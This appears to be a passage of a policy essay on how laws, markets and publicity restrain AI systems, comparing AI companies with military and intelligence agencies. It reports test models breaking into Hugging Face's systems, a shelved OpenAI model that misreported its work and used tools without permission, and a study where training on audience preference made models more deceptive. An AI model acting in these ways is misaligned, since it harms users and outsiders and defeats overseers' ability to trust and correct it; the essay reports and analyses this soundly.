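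SB 53's catastrophic risks include a model acting, without meaningful human oversight, in ways that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them. OpenAI's framework uses nearly the same words. Lawmakers therefore want AI to stay within some of the limits that people already face, even if it would score better by breaking them. But the law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The deaths behind the San Francisco lawsuits fall far below that threshold.

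Companies also have voluntary rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't release a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. An internal safety group recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The leaders responsible for the company's revenue therefore have a large say in when to give up some of it for safety.

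In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and backed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors. It may have done so partly for its reputation. A cautious company also has a commercial reason to want binding rules that apply to everyone, because they keep less careful rivals from taking its customers.

### Publicity and the shelved model

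Customers, plaintiffs and lawmakers learn from bad publicity about conduct they might otherwise have missed. Such publicity can also matter to investors, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

Over the summer, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI later deactivated. In August OpenAI paused some work on a more capable model, Astra, over cybersecurity risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model for that reason. OpenAI paused even though Anthropic, its closest rival, had not. Days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*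 (2026), Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, but dropped that release on September 28. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the new model was better than its predecessors at completing hard tasks without human help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas: it wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it wasn't reliable enough to release.

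This case closely resembles the choice described in the claim about states. The more capable system was also less restrained, and OpenAI decided not to sell it. The company gave up a chance to announce the model at its developer conference the next day, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

It is less clear how much publicity contributed. OpenAI's researchers found the faults in internal tests, before any customer had used the model, and Jain's explanation was about the results. Alarming headlines that summer had probably made it riskier to release a model with known faults, but the company might have held it back anyway. Customers would also have had their own reason to object, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product. Zeff called the decision a "rare case" among major developers.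 OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer, and it expects them to be even more capable.

Other forms of restraint are an ongoing expense. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new safety monitoring needs 20% more computing during development. A company that skipped the monitoring could spend the money on a better model.

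### When the market rewards bad conduct

Customers can also make AI less honest by preferring what dishonest AI produces. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. Another AI model played 20 members of the public with different personalities, each of whom picked the message they preferred.

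El and Zou then trained the writer to imitate whichever message most of the audience preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of both messages. They used 1,024 items for training on each task and 1,024 others for testing.

Training produced modest gains. Two equally good models should each win half of their contests. Sales pitches from the trained Llama model won about 56% of contests against the untrained model's, while Qwen's won barely more than half. The largest gain was in Qwen's social media posts, which won 57.5% after the second kind of training.

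El and Zou used GPT-4o to flag messages with harmful content. With the second kind of training, the share it flagged changed as follows.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
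| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model invented a silicone watch case when the product description hadn't mentioned silicone. But most of the rates started low. The paper's summary reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, although the gain comes from the first kind of training and the rise from the second.

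Deception and success did not always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly sold better, and Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. Some of the dishonesty may be a side effect of the training. But the audience did nothing to stop it, and the simulated gains carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou checked, where participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

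The experiment had no returns, bad reviews, lawsuits or regulators. A real customer whose silicone case turned out to be plastic could send it back, and US law prohibits deceptive sales practices. El and Zou therefore measured the pressure that competition creates before most of the checks on it take effect.

Competition has affected companies' promises as well as their models. In early 2026 Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would delay a model that might cause a catastrophe. It now promises a delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", Axios reported. The company therefore need not wait if it believes it is level with its rivals. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Axios that all the AI labs "succumb to the incentives". He blamed the companies for the race, arguing that it might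 not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

The checks differ most in how well they deal with harm to people who aren't customers. A rough formula for the market is

advantage per round = benefit buyers see − harm buyers notice − penalties the company expects

Harm that buyers don't notice, or that falls on someone else, lowers s only if it leads to a penalty. Suppose a results-driven assistant gives its buyers an extra benefit of 5 percentage points per round but does 3 points of harm to them and 10 to outsiders. If buyers notice half of their own harm and the company expects no penalties, s is 5 − 1.5, or 3.5%, and the assistant spreads even though the total harm is more than twice the benefit. Penalties would have to equal more than 35% of the harm to outsiders to make s negative. If all 13 points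 of harm fell on buyers who noticed them, s would be −8% even without penalties.

Boudry and Friederich offered airlines as evidence that competition can make a technology safer. A plane crash directly harms the airline's customers, because they are on board. An AI agent that deletes its user's files also harms the customer directly. Flattery is harder for customers to police because they may enjoy it while it harms them. In political advertising, the buyer is the candidate, who gains from disinformation while it harms voters. El and Zou point out that companies usually pay for this kind of harm only when a court finds them liable.

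OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a test, so no customer's choice played a part. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek. In such cases, outside pressure has to come from the law or publicity. After the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu supports the bill and cited unauthorized hacks of other companies as a reason to pass it.

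Consumer markets therefore strongly restrain AI systems from deceiving or disobeying their own users in ways those users can detect. For those faults s is probably negative, and a company may correct them within days or hold a model back. For harm that users don't notice, restraint depends on lawsuits, which are slow and uncertain. For harm to outsiders, it depends on new laws, public attention and what companies choose to do, and s may well be positive.

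In war, most of the harm falls on people other than the buyer. Even in civilian life, customers are the weakest check on harm to third parties, so the second premise depends mostly on how far armies and intelligence agencies escape courts, regulators and the press.

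## Which of these checks military and intelligence agencies escape

Armies and intelligence agencies escape most of the checks that restrain a company like OpenAI. The main AI laws exempt them, their victims can rarely sue, and secrecy hides many of their mistakes. They face some rules that chatbot companies don't, above all the law of armed conflict, but states mostly enforce those rules on themselves.

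### The exclusions in AI law

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts an AI system in so far as someone sells or uses it "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on the purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. Because the purpose must be exclusive, a company that sells the same system to an army and a police force has to comply with the Act, although the army's own use stays exempt. A system built for an army also comes under the Act if a police force later adopts it.

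Lawmakers explained in a recital, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, that they considered public international law a more suitable framework for military AI, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on Verfassungsblog, argues that the national security part of the exemption contradicts earlier rulings by the EU's court. In 2020, for example, the court held that EU law applies when a government makes phone companies hand over data for national security. The article also warns that national security, which is exempt, is hard to separate in practice from public security, which isn't.

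In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature a convention that commits countries to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 3(4) excludes national defence entirely. Article 3(2) is slightly stricter about national security. A country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that it still follows international law, including human rights law, and respects its democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) overstates this provision by calling it a "blanket exemption", but the condition adds little because countries have to obey international law anyway.

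California's SB 53 has a gap in the same place. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government.

### Suing a government and its suppliers

Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a state in its own courts unless the state agrees. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, the US Congress agreed to many kinds of suit, but not to those over officials' policy judgements, the military's combat activities in wartime, or harm that occurs in a foreign country, which is where the United States usually fights. A family abroad whose house an American drone destroys by mistake therefore has practically no claim in an American court. The military sometimes makes condolence payments, but it decides whether to pay and how much.

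Suppliers have a separate defence against lawsuits. David Boyle, a Marine copilot, survived when his helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia in 1983, but he drowned because he couldn't get out. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and that other equipment blocked its handle. A jury awarded him $725,000. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal law can protect a supplier from such a claim if the government approved a reasonably precise design, the equipment matched it, and the supplier passed on any danger that it knew about and the government didn't. The Court reasoned that suppliers who feared lawsuits would refuse to build what the government wanted or charge more for it.

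This defence is harder to apply to a neural network than to a helicopter hatch. The Court gave the example of an official who orders stock helicopters by model number. The government has no real interest in how their hatches open, so the manufacturer stays liable. An army that buys a general-purpose AI model off the shelf is in much the same position. But if the army specifies a hit rate and the supplier trains a system until it reaches that rate, a court would have to decide whether a target score is a precise enough specification of the conduct that produced it. The duty to warn also gives suppliers little reason to look for faults, since it covers only dangers they already know about.

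In April 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed suppliers' protection from lawsuits. A Taliban operative who worked for the contractor Fluor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan had blown himself up there in 2016, killing five people and leaving Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, with permanent brain injuries. The army mainly blamed Fluor, which had failed to supervise the man and had let him borrow the tools he used to make the bomb. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit because it arose from combat operations. *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) revived it by six votes to three, holding that a contractor is protected only for what the government ordered or authorized.

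Plaintiffs suing military contractors can now get further by showing that the contractor departed from what the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*. The dissenting justices objected that such trials would interfere with the government's ability to wage war. Congress could still restore contractors' broader protection by statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes.

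These rulings give AI suppliers more reason to build systems that follow orders than systems that show restraint. A supplier can expect a lawsuit if its targeting system attacks things the army told it to leave alone, but it still has a defence if the system kills civilians in a way its approved specifications allow.

Even a good claim can fail if the evidence is secret. Elsea and Liu (2022), in *The State Secrets Privilege*, trace the modern rule to a 1953 case over the deaths of three civilians aboard a military aircraft that was testing secret electronics. Their widows sued, and the Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the judge. The Supreme Court accepted the refusal, holding that the government may withhold evidence if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. Years later, the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report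 online, and she and other plaintiffs argued that it contained no secrets about the equipment. The courts declined to reopen the case.

Once a court upholds the state secrets privilege, the plaintiff's need for the evidence cannot override it, and sometimes the whole case ends. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to settle a contract dispute over stealth technology because the contractor's defence would have revealed secrets, and it left both sides where they were before the suit. Secrecy can therefore prevent victims from recovering damages and a ministry from recovering what it paid for a system that doesn't work.

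### Classification and the single buyer

Public complaints helped make OpenAI withdraw a flattering model within four days. Classification prevents that kind of pressure, because only people with a security clearance may see how a secret system behaves, and they can go to prison for telling a journalist. President Obama's 2009 executive order on classification forbids officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but the officials who decide what to classify are often the ones who would be embarrassed.

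Publicity still partly checks these agencies when an operation leaves visible results. In August 2021 an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike at first but admitted its mistake 19 days after the attack, by which time reporters had reconstructed the targeted driver's movements. It punished nobody. Reporters can count the dead and interview the neighbours in a case like this, but if software had recommended the target, they would have had trouble finding out why.

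The people who suffer from a bad strike aren't customers, so they can't take their business elsewhere. In the earlier example, an assistant gave its buyers 5 points of benefit per round and did 13 points of harm. If all 13 points fall on foreign civilians and the buyer ignores them, then under the rough formula for a market, the system spreads unless the buyer expects penalties equal to more than 5/13 of the harm, or about 38%. Armies don't ignore all of the harm, because friendly fire kills their own soldiers and civilian deaths can turn a population or an ally against them.

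A defence ministry is also usually the only domestic customer for a missile, and the maker needs its government's permission to sell abroad. Such a dominant buyer can spread ruthless systems across a whole industry by asking for them, or it can use its contracts to impose restraint much faster than millions of separate shoppers could. Which it does depends on its policy, and US policy changed in June 2026.

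### What the United States changed in June 2026

President Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Its detailed rules were in the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which banned nine uses of AI. Some of the bans covered conduct that was already illegal, such as unlawful discrimination. Others went further, for example by barring agencies from using AI to infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim.

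The framework also required tests before agencies used "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that could seriously endanger security, rights or safety. An agency had to show that the AI suited the task better than the alternatives and test it in realistic conditions. If the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it. This rule made the agency, as the buyer, consider harm to outsiders, which buyers otherwise have little reason to do. However, an agency's chief AI officer could waive the requirements for a year at a time. Agencies also had 180 days to comply, and the requirements were in full effect for only a little over a year.

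On June 5, 2026, President Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

| Subject | Under the 2024 framework | Under NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | AI only with rigorous testing and trained human oversight | No specific rule |
| Presidential decisions on nuclear weapons | A human had to stay "in the loop" for critical steps | No specific rule |
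| Intelligence reports based solely on AI output | Had to carry a warning to the reader | No specific rule |
| Tests before use | Risk assessment, realistic trial and, where practicable, independent review of high-impact AI | Testing of AI systems generally, by methods that agencies had 120 days to draft |
| Records | Yearly inventory of high-impact uses and a public count of waivers | Reporting rules left to a later policy |

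NSPM-11 first requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and get the most advanced models to their staff "without delay". The AI they adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They may not use it to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The White House planned a classified annex in the same period, and a separate policy on AI in national security systems was also due by then, partly from the Committee on National Security Systems. Trump re-established that committee in the same month (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*).

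"Steerability" in NSPM-11 means the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, so a system that ruthlessly pursues its commander's objective is perfectly steerable. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and correct it, which helps only if somebody wants to correct it.

The memorandum also removes a check that suppliers had provided. Agencies must make sure that no company can switch off, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that a mission depends on, and end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The rule followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over usage restrictions.

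The administration defends these changes by arguing that earlier rules slowed adoption while rivals pressed ahead. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum will give soldiers and intelligence officers the best AI while ensuring responsible use. The privacy group EPIC responds in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that nothing replaces the 2024 framework's concrete protections. It also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy of American citizens, although non-citizens in the country have many of the same rights.

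Two former officials are more positive in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon under Biden, finds more continuity than change. He approves of making commanders responsible for AI, but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, says the government depends on technology it cannot build. He thinks the memorandum moves testing into the agencies and makes trustworthiness a condition of the contract.

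Their reading is compatible with EPIC's, since a government can keep its principles and drop the procedures that put them into effect. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) makes this point about civil liberties, saying that the commitments are unusually clear but no dedicated body or reporting requirement enforces them. As is usual for presidential directives, nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum either. One protection survived because Congress had already put it in a statute, which a president can't repeal alone. The defence act for 2025 states that AI must not compromise the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

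### Rules that only armed forces face

The law of armed conflict imposes stricter duties on armies than any consumer law imposes on chatbots. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and, if in doubt, treat a person as a civilian. They must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. These rules apply whatever weapon an army uses, and they require restraint that results-driven AI might lack. They appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 countries have joined. The United States hasn't joined, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law.

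Enforcement is much weaker, because states usually investigate their own forces. After an American aircraft killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military disciplined 16 service members and brought no criminal charges. The International Criminal Court can prosecute when states fail to, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined it. In 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but none of them is in custody.

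Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine, before it reaches the battlefield, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts similar reviews as a matter of policy. In principle this is a stronger check than AI companies face before they release a general-purpose model, but the state reviews itself, doesn't have to publish the result, and has no outside body checking its work. Only a minority of the treaty's members are known to have a standing procedure for these reviews.

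AI makes these reviews harder too. Retraining can change a system's behaviour after lawyers have approved it. Software that only recommends targets might not count as a weapon, even if officers nearly always follow its advice. And a review examines only whether an army could use the weapon lawfully, not whether a more restrained system would have done the same job.

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It is one of the few legal penalties that can reach a powerful individual, so it gives a careful officer a reason to reject an unpredictable system. However, the doctrine applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one. A commander who deliberately sends out a system that will kill civilians is directly liable, but if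 the system kills them unexpectedly, possibly no one has committed a crime. This gap matters more now that NSPM-11 relies so heavily on the chain of command.

Legislatures can cut off money, hold hearings and pass binding limits. In Germany, the armed forces need parliament's consent before they fight abroad. The US Congress has similar powers over budgets and law, and both Nguyen and Horowitz want it to use them on military AI. To do that, Congress first needs to know how the military is using AI. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications the executive considers privileged (Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). AI suppliers know things about their models that officials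 may not, so the order could restrict one of lawmakers' best sources of information.

Allies can refuse to supply weapons or share intelligence. In September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 arms export licences for Israel because it saw a clear risk that Israel would use the equipment to violate the law of armed conflict. It largely exempted parts for the F-35 fighter, since stopping them would have disrupted a programme that many allies share. Such pressure works best on countries that import their weapons, and is much less effective against the three powers that matter most in AI, which mostly build their own.

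### Spying and cyber operations

Intelligence agencies escape even some of these rules. The law of armed conflict applies only during an armed conflict, and most spying and hacking takes place outside one. International law has no general ban on peacetime espionage. States also disagree about whether malicious code is a weapon that needs an Article 36 review.

Deniability is another problem, because victims can't hold an attacker responsible until they know who it was. In June 2017 malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, ten times SB 53's threshold for catastrophic damage. Most of the harm fell on businesses that had nothing to do with the war in Ukraine. The American and British governments publicly blamed the Russian military eight months later. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian officers, none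 of whom has stood trial.

American law restricts covert action, meaning operations in which the government intends to conceal its role. The president must approve each one and inform the intelligence committees of Congress, or in exceptional cases only eight congressional leaders. The members informed can object in private or try to withhold money, but they can't appeal to the public. Courts are even less able to intervene. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the government can keep secrets out of court even when they seem to be public knowledge, so long as it hasn't confirmed them. A detainee in that case wanted testimony from former contractors of the Central Intelligence Agency.

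Leaks have sometimes made up for this. After Edward Snowden disclosed the National Security Agency's programmes in 2013, Congress took two years to end the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The European Court of Human Rights first ruled in 2018 that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, and did not give its final judgment until 2021. Both corrections depended on one person breaking the law, and they came far too late to affect an agency's next choice of software. Other cases are still in the courts, including a dispute over FBI surveillance and religious discrimination that the Supreme Court sent back to the trial court in April 2026, according to Law360's *High Court Sends FBI’s State Secrets Privilege Case Back To District Court* (2026).

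The change of June 2026 probably mattered more for intelligence and cyber operations than for weapons. The 2024 framework left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's own directive, which stayed in force while the Pentagon revised it. But the framework's own tests lapsed with it. These covered AI that tracks people in real time by biometrics alone or labels someone a suspected terrorist, as well as malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight and could spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure.

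### China and Russia

China and Russia have accepted many of the same rules as the democracies, including Additional Protocol I. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they don't apply to its army, much as the AI Act doesn't apply to European armies.

The difference is in who can enforce these checks. China's army answers to the Communist Party, and no independent court, free press or elected parliament can investigate it. The party disciplines its generals harshly and has removed several of the most senior in recent years, but the official reasons were corruption and disloyalty rather than harm to foreigners. In 2022 Russia left the European Convention on Human Rights and made spreading "false information" about its armed forces a crime, with up to 15 years in prison. A Russian reporter who investigated a mistaken strike as American reporters did in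 Kabul would risk prison. Neither country publishes its weapons reviews, so outsiders can't judge how strict they are.

The second premise is therefore true of security buyers in general, but it applies more strongly to intelligence agencies than to armies, and to China and Russia than to most democracies. A country with stronger checks can also cite this gap as a reason to weaken them. In NSPM-11 the White House complains that competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight, and it wants the United States to move faster. Biden's officials faced the same competitors in 2024 and still wrote the framework, so rivalry alone can't explain why it lapsed.

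## Which results can be measured in war and intelligence

Outsiders can rarely punish an army or an intelligence agency for a bad system, so what it buys depends largely on how it judges its own success. The third premise is that such organisations judge themselves by measurable results. This is plausible for an air-defence battery, which either shoots down a missile or fails to, but less plausible for an alliance meant to deter attacks, because when no attack comes it is hard to tell whether the alliance prevented one.

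### How soon anyone can tell

Military writers usually divide war into three levels. At the tactical level, results such as a target hit or a message intercepted come from single engagements, and people learn of them within seconds or hours. A drone's camera often shows the explosion, and a decrypted message makes sense only if it was decrypted correctly. Crews sometimes mistake a decoy for a tank, but frequent engagements give them many chances to discover such errors.

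Operational results, such as ground held or supplies cut, come from whole campaigns and take weeks or months to appear. Ground held is easy to map, but it is harder to judge whether supplies have been cut, because an enemy can draw on stocks or find another route. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force dropped sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos, and used computers in Thailand to direct bombers to the trucks. It claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 20,000 trucks in one dry season. Senate staff reported in 1971 that the Air Force's claims for one year greatly exceeded the number of trucks American diplomats thought existed in all of North Vietnam. The next spring, North Vietnam still had enough supplies in the South for a major offensive with tanks.

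Strategic results, such as deterrence, a lasting settlement or a change in a rival's intentions, can take years to appear, and nobody can rerun history to see what caused them. Suppose a government wants to know whether a new deterrent has cut the yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 1%. A peaceful year has a probability of 99% if the deterrent works and 98% if it doesn't, so each peaceful year multiplies the odds that it works by 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.01. Doubling the odds would take about 68 peaceful years. Someone testing whether a missile hits 60% or 40% of the time would, on average, double the odds on the right answer in about nine shots.

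Intelligence warnings are hard to score because the response to a warning may prevent the attack it predicted. In the spring of 1973 Israel raised its military readiness because it feared an Egyptian attack. No attack came, and the government couldn't be sure whether its preparations had prevented one. In October it waited to mobilize until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. Forecasts are easier to score. David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and reported in 2014 that the analysts had correctly judged whether an event was likely about 94% of the time. An agency can therefore measure how well it predicts a rival's actions, but it still can't measure how the rival would have acted under a different policy.

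### Body counts and graded hamlets in Vietnam

General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam until 1968, hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than North Vietnam could replace them. The war had no front line to show who was winning, so officials came to rely on the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported. Officers with high counts could expect better evaluations.

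In Operation Speedy Express, a six-month campaign in the Mekong Delta that began in late 1968, an American division reported killing almost 10,900 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons. The army's inspector general later estimated that the operation had caused between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed other army generals who had served in Vietnam, about 60% said units often inflated the body count, and only 2% considered it a valid measure of progress.

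Even an honest count of enemy dead would have been a poor guide to progress in the Vietnam War, because roughly 200,000 North Vietnamese men reached military age each year. Pentagon analysts also found that communist forces started most of the firefights, which let them limit their own losses.

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in 1967, was a more serious attempt to measure progress towards the war's political aim. Every month American advisers graded more than 12,000 hamlets from A to E on 18 indicators of security and development, with a separate category for hamlets under communist control. In January 1968 the system rated about two thirds of South Vietnam's people as living in relatively secure places. At the end of that month communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive.

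Many advisers spoke little Vietnamese, and each had dozens of hamlets to grade. From 1970 the army tried to make the grading more reliable by asking advisers factual questions and having a computer calculate the grades from their answers, so that they couldn't simply award the grades their superiors wanted. By the early 1970s the system rated over 90% of the population as relatively secure. That may have been roughly right, but South Vietnam fell to North Vietnam's regular army in 1975, and a survey of hamlets couldn't measure whether the South's army would withstand such an attack.

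### Ukraine's points for drone units

Ukraine now ties a unit's supply of equipment to its measured results. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," said Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency behind the scheme. Drone crews film their strikes and submit the recordings through DELTA, the military's battlefield information system. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Confirmed claims earn points, which the unit spends on equipment in Brave1 Market, a government online store.

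The first unit to order through the store got its drones in six days, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Brave1 Market*. By April 2026, 95% of drone units had joined, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026) reports. Two months later, the Ukrainian article *Дрони без бюрократії* (2026) reported that units had ordered over 33 billion hryvnias' worth of goods in less than a year, including more than half a million drones. Orders have since passed $2 billion, and goods in stock arrive in about eight days, according to Mukhina's *What do front-line units pick most from Ukraine’s unique 1,800-item weapons store?* (2026). Because successful units get more equipment and decide which models to buy, the scheme also selects among manufacturers. Its pace is close to that of the weekly rounds in the invented wartime example.

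Ukraine gives drone operators points for each type of result, and these scores define what counts as success. In an early version, killing a soldier earned 6 points and destroying a tank earned 40, according to Euromaidan Press's *Politico: Ukrainian drone operators get game-styled points for Russian kills*. In September 2025, the government doubled the reward for hitting personnel and made a capture worth ten times as much as a kill, according to Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program*. *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’* lists the new scores as 120 points for capturing a soldier and 25 for killing a drone operator.

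Suppose a crew flying 100 missions can expect to kill 30 soldiers if it hunts infantry, or destroy 6 tanks if it hunts tanks. These success rates are invented, and the example assumes that a tank was still worth 40 points.

| Tariff | 100 missions against infantry | 100 missions against tanks |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points per soldier | 180 points | 240 points |
| 12 points per soldier | 360 points | 240 points |

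The crew should switch from tanks to infantry even though its drones, its skill and the enemy have not changed. In general, hunting infantry used to score higher than hunting tanks only if it succeeded more than 6.7 times as often, and the threshold is now 3.3 times. The government changed the scoring because Russia was attacking with more infantry, so here the proxy followed the military need.

A tariff can also reward restraint. Ukraine's gives 12 points for a kill and 120 for a prisoner. Suppose a crew finds a lone soldier who might surrender, and a strike would have a 60% chance of killing him. The strike is worth 7.2 points on average, so trying to capture him is worth more if the attempt has better than a 6% chance of success. If a prisoner earned only 12 points, the attempt would need better than a 60% chance. A system designed only to maximise points would therefore often try to capture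 the soldier under Ukraine's tariff.

However, its restraint would last only as long as the reward for taking prisoners stayed high. Ukraine values prisoners because it can exchange them for its own captured soldiers, and its cabinet could lower the reward if the country held enough of them. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister in charge of the scheme, called assigning values to lives "pretty much emotionless". A soldier who holds back out of mercy, or because the law forbids killing someone who is surrendering, doesn't depend on the reward to do so.

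The rewards are large enough to matter. Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026) values 1.7 million points earned by the National Guard at $195 million, or about $115 a point. If the 2025 tariff still applied, a unit would earn about $1,400 worth of equipment for a kill and about $13,800 worth for a capture.

Video makes Ukraine's counts of Russian losses far more trustworthy than the body counts of the Vietnam War, but the strategy is similar. In January 2026 Fedorov, by then defence minister, set a goal of 50,000 Russian losses a month, well above most estimates of Russia's recruitment. Even with video of almost every strike, Ukraine may not know how many losses would make Russia settle.

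### Lavender and the demand for targets

Israel's army reportedly measured its progress in Gaza at an even earlier step, by how many targets it could produce. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, describes an AI system of that name. Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants, such as their patterns of communication, and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

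The officers said the army approved general use of the system about two weeks into the war, after a check of several hundred of its targets found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. For junior militants, the remaining human check was often to confirm that the target was a man, which one officer said took him about 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could approve all 37,000 names in just over five 40-hour weeks. If the sample's 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 names would have been wrong.

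The error rate probably didn't stay accurate. One officer said superiors kept shouting for more targets, and on days when the list ran out his team lowered the rating a person needed to qualify. Lowering it adds people the system is less certain about, so we can learn little about them from a check made at a higher threshold. Another source said the training data had counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. In that case, even a "correct" match could be a civilian.

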